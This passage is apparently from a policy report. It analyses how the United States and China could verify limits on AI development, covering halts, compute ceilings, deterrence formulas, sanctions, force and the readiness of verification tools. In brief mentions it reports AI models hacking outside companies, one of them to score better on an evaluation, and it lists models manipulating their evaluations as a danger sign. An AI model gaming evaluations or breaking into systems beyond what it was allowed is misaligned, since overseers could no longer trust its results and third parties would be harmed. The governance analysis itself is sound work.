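Domestic politics would probably be a bigger obstacle to a halt than to verified limits, at least in the United States. A halt would immediately cost companies and investors money, whereas the government could start on some verified limits, such as a chip registry, under its existing export-control powers. Either option would eventually require Americans to accept Chinese inspectors.

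### What the United Nations and other countries can contribute

The United Nations cannot impose an agreement on either country, because both have a veto in the Security Council. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The UN could still help with the disagreement about the danger through its scientific panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers, has co-chaired. American officials may dismiss a warning from Beijing, and Chinese officials may dismiss one from a company in San Francisco. A finding signed by experts from both countries would be harder to dismiss, although the panel can assess only what governments and companies let it see.

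On 23 September the Security Council heard proposals from the heads of two of those companies. Amodei suggested beginning with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building a global alert system and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the council a reason for caution. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer, and when his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thinks the greater risk is that a few companies and countries will control AI.

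Many governments share that concern, which is part of the appeal of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. None of its 29 founding members was a major Western democracy. If the United States ignores the UN while China builds up its own organisation, there may soon be two sets of standards and no inspectors accepted by both sides.

Some other countries could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control essential steps in making chips, and could insist that every new chip be entered in a registry. A country that both rivals trust could host the neutral data centre for checking their records or build one of the three recorders for each cable. Singapore took part in a broadly similar inspection in June 2025, when its police and US Commerce Department agents visited Megaspeed's sites together.

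The number of countries needed depends on how low the limit is set. Few countries could assemble enough chips for a frontier-scale run, so an agreement on those runs could begin with the United States, China and a handful of others. But companies in dozens of countries could buy or rent enough chips to exceed MIRI's much lower limit. A halt would therefore need far more members, including countries that have never trained a frontier model and would be promising never to try, such as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Since November these four, like Singapore, have needed American licences for most of their advanced chips, so they may be slow to believe that a registry run with the US government's help is meant for safety.

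## Designing a bargain and responding to a breach

An agreement between the United States and China will last only while each government expects to do better by keeping it than by cheating. That depends on how much a government would gain by cheating, how likely it is to be caught and how severe the consequences would be.

### When keeping an agreement pays

Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss from getting caught, and p the chance of detection. Both G and L are relative to keeping the agreement. On average, cheating brings in (1 − p) × G and costs p × L. A government that goes by the average will comply if the cost is larger:

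**p × L > (1 − p) × G, which is the same as p > G ÷ (G + L)**

If G equals L, detection has to be more likely than not. If G is four times L, the chance of detection has to exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to 67%, so weaker inspections can be enough if the penalty is larger.

Leaders will act on their own estimates of G and L. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins the whole contest. The article disputes this view, but a president who holds it will estimate that G is very high.

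Aarne and Petrie built a more detailed model of the choice in their study of FlexHEG. They give keeping the agreement a value of 1, and give both losing an AI race and a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, a value of 0. Cheating first then pays if:

**value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1**

In one example, winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and racing has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating would then make sense only if a government's chance of winning were above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. If its rival noticed at once and both raced from the same starting point, that chance would be only about 50%.

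The table applies the detection formula to this model. It assumes that a cheat who goes undetected always wins the race, unless the race ends in catastrophe, and that a cheat who gets caught has an even chance of winning.

| Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% |
| 2 | 33% | 51% |
| 3 | 10% | No level is enough |

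In the last row, even a government caught immediately would expect 1.35 from an equal race, which is more than the agreement is worth to it. Inspections alone could not hold such a government to the agreement, so it would need to face further penalties or receive something valuable for staying in. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model probably understates the appeal of cheating, because most governments would rather lose to a human rival than to an AI.

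The two middle rows differ only in how dangerous a race is. Leaders who come to fear a catastrophe more will keep an agreement even if inspections are much weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The following year, the two governments signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have not had a comparable scare.

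### Detecting a breach in time

Detection deters only if it comes early enough for others to act. Suppose that monitoring has a 10% chance of exposing a secret project each month. Over a six-month project, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. But if other governments need two months to respond, exposure must come in the first four months, and the chance of that is only 34%. For the chance of timely exposure to reach 80%, the project would have to last 18 months, or monitoring would need about a 33% chance of exposing it each month.

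Slow projects are therefore much easier to deter. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost five years for a frontier-scale run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and monitoring this good would almost certainly expose it in time. The same site would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in three days. One such breach would gain the cheater little, since much stronger models already exist, but a series of them could help develop better training methods.

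### Whether a halt makes cheating more tempting

A halt raises G because even a slow secret project could overtake developers who have stopped.

Pacing can leave G high too. The permitted models would be stronger, so a cheater would start closer to whatever ability gives a decisive advantage. If AI systems were doing most of the research, a few months of unrestricted work might produce a lead that kept growing. Cheating would not require a hidden site, because a company limited to using 15% of its chips for research could switch all of them to research overnight and have nearly seven times the permitted amount. A halt that leaves chips serving customers has the same weakness.

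Pacing also lets a government answer a small breach with a small response. If one country used 20% of its chips for research instead of 15%, the other could allow its own companies 20% until the breach stopped. The natural response to a broken halt, by contrast, is to restart development, which ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a deal that only verifies compliance collapsed, a large amount of computing power could go into a sudden, dangerous race. Fear of that race might deter cheating, but restarting would also endanger the country that did it, so a cheat might not believe the threat.

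On balance, a halt depends more on finding undeclared chips because it makes slow, hidden projects more rewarding, while pacing development depends more on closely monitoring declared chips, especially near the point where AI can automate research.

### Threatening trade and chip supplies

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent's reason for rejecting a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal under which American companies would slow down too.

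China's supplies of chips and rented computing are the obvious things to restrict. IFP's recommendations in Noahpinion similarly include extending the American lead over China, partly to increase US leverage. In the formula, losing access to chips would add to L. It would also give China more to lose by refusing a deal in the first place.

A threat like this works only if China believes that the pressure will end when it complies, and not before. Washington's record is poor on both counts. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it approved sales of the more capable H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return. The restrictions on rented chips in November 2026 increased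 the pressure, but the AI safety talks had left out export controls, so China could not get those restrictions lifted by accepting limits on AI.

The threat to withhold Nvidia's chips also weakens as a bargaining tool each year that Huawei improves. China's plan for a domestic supply chain is older than the American controls, and Carnegie reported that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products.

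China can also retaliate. It controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it paused its most sweeping controls on them as part of a deal in which Washington shelved a new export rule. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported in September that the two countries had extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November. A broad trade threat would put that truce at risk. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in a student essay contest, says that companies have rerouted their supply chains to avoid tariffs.

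A narrow exchange seems more promising than a general threat. The United States could, for instance, license a set number of chips for each group of data centres that China opened to inspection, and stop issuing licences if the inspections ended. American officials would have to accept giving up some of their lead, and allies who enforce export controls at Washington's request would want a say.

### Sharing compute and research

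Benefits make the agreement worth more to keep. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind in the race could offer concessions to the leader. In their example, winning the race is worth 1.35, so a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 0.8 × 1.35, or 1.08, from racing. It would reject an agreement worth 1 but accept it if concessions raised its value to 1.1. China might, for example, accept stricter inspections than the United States does, or offer better terms on rare earths.

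The usual offer to other countries is access to computing power. Under MIRI's proposal, coalition members could use shared clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Remote access is safer to offer than chips because the hosts can withdraw it and members cannot divert the hardware to a hidden site. But because hosts can withdraw access, a government worried about foreign control of its economy may prefer to own its chips.

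The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States and China publish their latest research on AI alignment and control. It argues that the United States might publish some of this work even if China did not reciprocate, because an uncontrolled Chinese model would endanger Americans too. That is a good reason to publish, but it makes the research a weak bargaining chip, since China could get it without giving anything in return. Some methods make models more capable as well as safer, so each government would want to review what its companies released.

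### A pact built on warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's authority against money laundering, would avoid negotiating a speed for AI development. In Wagman (2026), *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, the two countries agree in advance on signs of approaching danger and on what each must do when they appear. The suggested signs include:

- a rapid increase in the AI research that AI systems do on their own
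- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual rise in computing use
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what the systems are doing

Developers would slow or stop specified work before a dangerous ability arrived if the signs showed it approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is rational.

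This requires much less of both governments today than a halt does, and they need not agree on how AI should be used. It also fits a condition that Chinese state television set out before the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". Negotiators could use Wagman's list as a first draft of that distinction.

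But most of the signs appear inside a company long before a rival government can see them. A company whose models suddenly begin doing their own research would have to report this just when continuing in secret looked most valuable, so the brake would have to work when G was highest. Several signs have arguably appeared already. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and a month later OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies to score better on an evaluation. Negotiators would have to decide how much further each trend could go, and independent measurements of the same trend have already conflicted. A rise in computing use is the easiest sign to check from outside, so a pact could begin by using that to trigger closer inspection.

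### States that stay outside

A halt eventually has to reach every country that could build a dangerous model, but MIRI argues that a coalition could begin without universal membership. It would include the United States, China and countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control parts of the chip supply chain. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the machines to make them, and check that nobody was using members' data centres remotely for banned work. They would bar their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, so a researcher could not avoid the rules by moving abroad. Countries that stayed out would face bans on selling AI services to members and, if necessary, sanctions.

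MIRI concedes that countries outside the agreement would still cause trouble. Someone has to pay to monitor them, their companies could undercut those that follow the rules, and a member could secretly move its own research to one of them. The most serious case is a government that thinks it can build superintelligence before anyone stops it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted they would succeed, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

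MIRI expects the outsiders' chips to break down and become obsolete, but AI chips seem to wear out slowly. Old chips would also stay competitive if the halt stopped work on better ones, as MIRI's draft would. The coalition therefore needs the countries with the most chips from the start. It could attract them by offering members the best terms for access to chips, adapting the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) recommendation that US export policy sort countries into tiers and use chip access as leverage.

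The plan assumes that China has joined, so it does not solve the problem of China. By withholding supplies, a coalition without China could slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because China already has about two million H100-equivalents and makes its own chips.

### From a question to sanctions

MIRI's draft treaty sets out what would happen after a suspected breach. Under the articles that Scher and colleagues wrote for this purpose:

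1. A government tells the suspect what worries it. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. If the explanation fails to satisfy, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Both sides must approve the inspectors, and each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year.
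3. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, the Council can recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes.

Five days is fast for a diplomatic reply, but in that time a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 17 times the limit in the draft, though only about 3% of a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Asking a question also warns the suspect, who may have time to empty a small site. A government with credible evidence can request an inspection without asking first, which would usually be wiser when the evidence is about hidden chips.

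The voting rule is a more serious flaw. The Council decides on inspections by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under that rule, a council of two could stop an inspection only if both members agreed.

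Sanctions would add to L, but they work unevenly. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite heavy UN sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The United States and China are too important to the world economy for others to isolate easily, and sanctions between them would hurt both. If either broke the agreement, the main penalty would probably be that the other would stop restraining its own AI development.

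The parties can impose stronger penalties if they prepare them in advance. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres, chips that need several governments' approval to keep running, and data centres placed in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. Each would make L larger and more certain. The shutdown switch would also be a weapon, since a government planning an attack for other reasons could use it first.

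Some agreements survive a breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. This is more likely to work after a small violation than after the discovery of a secret data centre, which would make everyone wonder how many others there were.

### Using force

The draft allows any member to take protective action, even against a country outside the agreement, if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. The member must first try measures such as sanctions, unless time is too short. It must also limit harm to civilians and publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise in advance not to retaliate.

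Scher and colleagues argue that governments will use force against a grave enough threat whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state openly when they would do so. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built and that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

These precedents involve powerful countries attacking weaker ones. Neither the United States nor China is likely to treat a strike on its data centres as a lawful protective action, even if it had signed an agreement allowing one, and both have nuclear weapons. A threat of force between them is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. The threat is more credible against a smaller country, although governments may hesitate to join an agreement that authorises attacks on its members.

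Force also has to be used early. Bombing a data centre stops a training run, but once the model is finished, its owner can keep copies elsewhere. Governments would therefore feel pressure to strike before the evidence was clear.

### False alarms

Most alarms may be false even if the monitoring is good. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules, and that monitoring catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so if a government punished every flagged site, nearly three-quarters of those punished would be honest.

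Requiring further checks reduces false alarms but lets more violators escape. If each suspect site had to fail a second, independent check with the same error rates, about 16 correct alarms and two or three false ones would remain. A third check would remove almost all the false alarms, but only 73% of violators would fail all three, less than the 80% needed to deter a government whose gain from cheating is four times its loss if caught.

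Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as well. If an honest government has a chance f of suffering the full penalty by mistake, complying becomes less attractive, and the condition changes to:

**p > (G + f × L) ÷ (G + L)**

Suppose a country would gain four times as much from an undetected breach as it would lose from being punished. If compliant countries face a 20% chance of wrongful punishment, the probability of detection needed to deter a breach rises from 80% to 84%. The political problem is larger, because a government that expects false accusations may never sign the agreement.

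Mistakes about a breach matter most when the response could include force. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that it had active weapons programmes. An AI agreement would produce similar disputes over secret evidence, with less time to settle them. The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns, but acknowledges that hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed record. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

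Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on temporary restrictions that any credible alarm would trigger. The suspect site might have to stop large jobs, or run its chips at a fraction of their speed, until inspectors had visited. These limits would keep a violator from finishing a prohibited job before the inspection, and the parties could compensate an innocent owner for the few days of computing it lost.

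## Judging what could be checked and how soon

Any response to a breach depends on inspectors being able to check whether developers are following the rule. How well they could do that depends on what the rule is and when governments need it. The main options are a halt, a compute ceiling and conditional permission. A compute ceiling limits the number of operations developers may use to train a model. Under conditional permission, developers may take the next step only after meeting a requirement, such as passing outside tests or waiting 60 days.

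### Which tools are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Working systems exist | Inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chips |
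| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, connection limits built into chips |

Most mechanisms that would best suit a treaty still need research, while many of those in use today depend on cooperation. A cloud company's records help a government police its own companies, but the US government could not rely on records that a Chinese company chose to hand over.

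Ansari considers inspection and power monitoring usable now and well suited to a treaty. Chip registries nearly meet both standards. With these tools, inspectors could confirm that known chips were switched off, but not how large a training run was. Confirming its size would take on-chip metering, proof of training or a good substitute.

The ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work, and no panel of experts has checked them. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. A usable mechanism may also not be good enough. For example, a power meter shows that a large site is running but is much less reliable at showing what the site is doing.

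### How long the rest would take

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls in their chips. The controls would then take another four years to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, so work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

That may be too late. Governments can require new features in chips because so few companies make chips, and Ansari expects this advantage to fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. The dates are rough, since they depend on how fast Chinese factories and decentralised training improve. But if the pessimistic date is right, even the fastest schedule leaves no room for delay.

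In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give faster estimates:

| Preparation | Time |
|---|---|
| Inspections to count chips | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security, including time to replace most old ones | 2–5 years |

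The estimates assume strong political support, which partly explains the difference. They date from November 2024 and count time only from when somebody begins serious work. Two years later, the pilots Amodo describes involve racks of servers, not whole data centres.

The estimate for slow connections looks fairly robust. Scher and Thiergart assumed that new methods would cut the traffic needed for training 10,000-fold and found that training would still need about 100 times more than their suggested cap. Reinforcement learning remains a weak point because it needs much less traffic.

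Other preparations could take longer. Scher and Thiergart expect a data centre both sides trust might need years of joint work. Protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments could take many years, and no one can verify limits on the use of a stolen copy. Harack and colleagues allow five years for rules on data centre computing, which matches the slow end of Scher and Thiergart's range for new chips.

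### How quickly new chips would displace old ones

The estimates differ partly over how long old chips would matter. Epoch AI's October 2026 figures show the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total in use grows at the same rate, every new chip has the safeguards and all the old chips stay in service, then:

**share of computing power without safeguards after t years = 1 ÷ 2.5^t**

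| Years after launch | Total grows 2.5-fold a year | Total grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | Under 3% | 20% |

If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, safeguards would cover 84% of it within two years. Scher and Thiergart's shorter estimate is therefore plausible if covering most computing power is enough, but four years is about right for a government that wants to cover nearly all of it. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a fifth of computing power would still lack safeguards after four years. Huawei would also have to adopt the safeguards, or the share without them would fall much more slowly in China.

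The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents today. If every new chip had safeguards starting tomorrow, the existing chips would make up a shrinking share of the total, but 1% of them could still complete a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

Delay makes this worse, because companies will keep selling unprotected chips while engineers develop the safeguards. At the recent growth rate, the stock of unprotected chips would be four times as large as today's after 18 months of development, and 39 times as large after four years. Governments that expect to need safeguards therefore have a strong reason to register chips now, while there are fewer to find.

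### Whether a shutdown is easier to verify

Supporters of a halt can argue that it avoids most of these delays. If the chips are meant to be off, inspectors only have to check that nothing is running, rather than distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s is switched off, apart from lights and security systems that use up to 100 kilowatts. An owner who hid computing within that allowance could run about 100 chips. At 40% of peak performance, they would need nearly ten months to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the site were instead serving customers, Kimpson and colleagues' best method would leave 5.9% of its capacity, or 5,900 chips, unexplained. At the same 40%, those chips would reach the limit in about five days.

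Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort at known sites, where the operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point.

However, this argument supports a shutdown, not the halt that MIRI drafted. MIRI would let existing AI services continue, so inspectors would still have to distinguish running models for customers from training. In practice, such a halt is a very low compute ceiling, which is harder to check than a high one. Shutting down declared sites also doesn't help anyone find hidden chips.

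A shutdown would also be hard to agree on and sustain. At the H100's original price of about $34,000, a site's 100,000 chips cost about $3.4 billion. If the owner expected them to last five years, each idle year would waste about $680 million, before counting lost sales. Hospitals and other essential services might also depend on the site. Scher and Thiergart would use shutdown only in "emergency or transitory situations". Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to join an agreement that lets permitted work continue.

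The case for a shutdown is therefore strong in an emergency that lasts weeks or months, when governments have no time to build anything better, but weak if the shutdown is meant to last decades.

A partial shutdown might last longer than a full one, since the working chips could still serve customers. If a site with 100,000 H100s could power only 10,000 of them, a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would take almost five years instead of about six months. Inspectors would need little more than seals and meters to check this. They would also have to limit connections between sites, because ten such sites working together could finish the run in about six months.

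### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Tools needed | Readiness | Intrusion | Benefits lost | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Chip counts, seals, power meters | Within a year | Low | Existing services and new models | No stricter limit is left, only penalties |
| Halt with services running | The same, plus proof that chips are not training and checks on researchers | Partly ready | High, because it covers scientists' work | New general-purpose models | Switch off the site |
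| Ceiling near the frontier | Chip counts, connection limits, reruns, later on-chip metering | About 2–5 years | Moderate, if a neutral facility examines the records | Some speed at the frontier | Switch off the site, though an oversized model may already exist |
| Conditional permission | The same, plus model tests and records of research | Uncertain | Very high | Fewest, if approvals are quick | A dangerous model may already exist |

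A ceiling and a halt that keeps services running have the same fallback, which is switching off the chips. A dispute could therefore turn either into a shutdown, even for a company that accepted a ceiling to avoid a halt. IFP warns that without better verification tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

Failure could do the most harm under conditional permission, because developers may build a powerful model before anyone decides whether it is safe. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates that a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a single drive, so the owner of a dangerous model may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

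The other difficulty with conditional permission is one that better hardware would not solve. Inspectors might prove that a developer ran the agreed tests on the right model, but Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to establish whether passing those tests means the model is safe. A ceiling on the number of operations has a milder version of this problem, because that number is only a rough guide to danger.

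How intrusive an inspection is depends partly on how long the inspectors need access. They might have to see the owner's code briefly to record what permitted work looks like on a power meter. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors could live on site, with limits on contact with their own country, until the secrets they had seen were out of date. If AI were advancing quickly, that might take a few months to a couple of years. Governments would probably struggle to recruit many experts on those terms.

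### Preparing now and deciding later

Governments could start building tools before they choose between these approaches. Barnett points out that much the same infrastructure could be used to halt AI development, slow it or steer it towards safer methods. It would be less useful to a government that accepted lower assurance, such as that from company reports or the threat of lawsuits.

IFP's recommendations from August 2026 are the most detailed plan for this work in the United States. A consortium led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would set targets, give grants and provide AI hardware for experiments. It would also coordinate the building of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to cheat the verification. Two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would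 fund prototypes and the underlying science.

The most useful idea may be a contest between teams that each control a small cluster. The teams would sign mock agreements, such as a ban on training, and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or proving that another team broke them. Many published tests used cooperative owners, so the contest would supply evidence that the field lacks. IFP acknowledges that contestants could not match a government's best spies.

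Simpler prizes could work on narrow problems. IFP cites an industry contest that paid out over $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs. Average speeds rose by factors of 2.3 to 11.3, and by as much as a factor of 150 in one category. Proofs of frontier training may need much larger gains, but the contest shows that modest sums can produce quick progress in this kind of research.

Little has been spent on verification technology, even though a treaty might depend on it. Baker and colleagues estimated that research funding was $4.1 million in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million to be announced in 2025. A single rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million, so the 2024 funding would have bought only one. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less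 than the $3.4 billion of chips in one large data centre.

The tools would also have to be acceptable to China, and funding alone would not ensure that. IFP admits that American government involvement could reduce other countries' confidence in them, but thinks speed matters more than international support at this stage. Putting speed first is risky because Beijing could reject finished equipment that its engineers had no part in designing. IFP also proposes discussing possible tools in the existing US–China dialogue, which would reduce this risk with little extra effort.

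Deciding later can also waste engineers' work. Amodo is asking companies and governments which claims they most need to verify, since some tools can support only one claim. If a team spends three years building tools to prove that chips do no training, it will not have built what a waiting period requires. Governments could reduce the waste by starting with tools that every approach needs, such as the registry and trusted power meters. Ansari would start work on registry standards and hardware security specifications now, and warns against laws that assume immature mechanisms already exist.

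Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including further algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six more would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that no one has recorded. Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return. IFP is more willing to accept the risk of waiting, and favours steps that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. Both positions support funding verification now, but they differ over how much AI development to allow in the meantime.

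### What one, three and eight years would allow

Waiting could give governments better tools, but a dangerous model may need less compute by then. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and IFP suggests a factor of at least 10. At the slowest of these rates, matching a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. At a factor of 10 a year, it would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit in MIRI's draft.

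If the United States and China needed an agreement within one year, they could verify a full or partial shutdown of declared sites. Verifying a halt that kept services running would depend heavily on inspectors, interviews and intelligence. So would verifying a ceiling, unless the governments enforced it by keeping most chips switched off. IFP thinks that a reliable international agreement today would probably need measures as blunt as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Each government could introduce conditional permission at home, backed by the threat of legal action, but neither could confirm that the other was applying it.

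A ceiling would benefit most from three years of well-funded work. By then, inspectors could have connection limits, secure processors on existing servers and perhaps a first trusted data centre. If chip companies met the fastest schedule and began selling protected chips after 18 months, these chips would provide about three-quarters of all computing power by the end of the third year. On the slowest schedule, no protected chips would be in use by then. The same equipment would allow more existing services to keep running during a halt. For conditional permission, a trusted data centre could confirm that a particular model had passed agreed tests, but monitoring the model's use in research would remain much harder.

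Even on the slower estimates, on-chip metering could be widespread after eight years. Governments could then enforce a ceiling with fewer visits and lower it as algorithms improved. They might have to lower it a long way. If efficiency kept tripling every year, 16 H100s could match today's frontier run in less than six months, and older chips without meters could do so unobserved. If it rose tenfold every year, the same run would take about four hours on one H100, though nobody can safely project that rate over eight years. If an early halt slowed efficiency gains to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, matching today's frontier run would still take more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

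Eight years of progress in safety research would help conditional permission the most, if it produced trustworthy tests. A shutdown would still be the simplest rule to check, but by then companies and public services would rely on AI far more, and few governments would be willing to switch it off.
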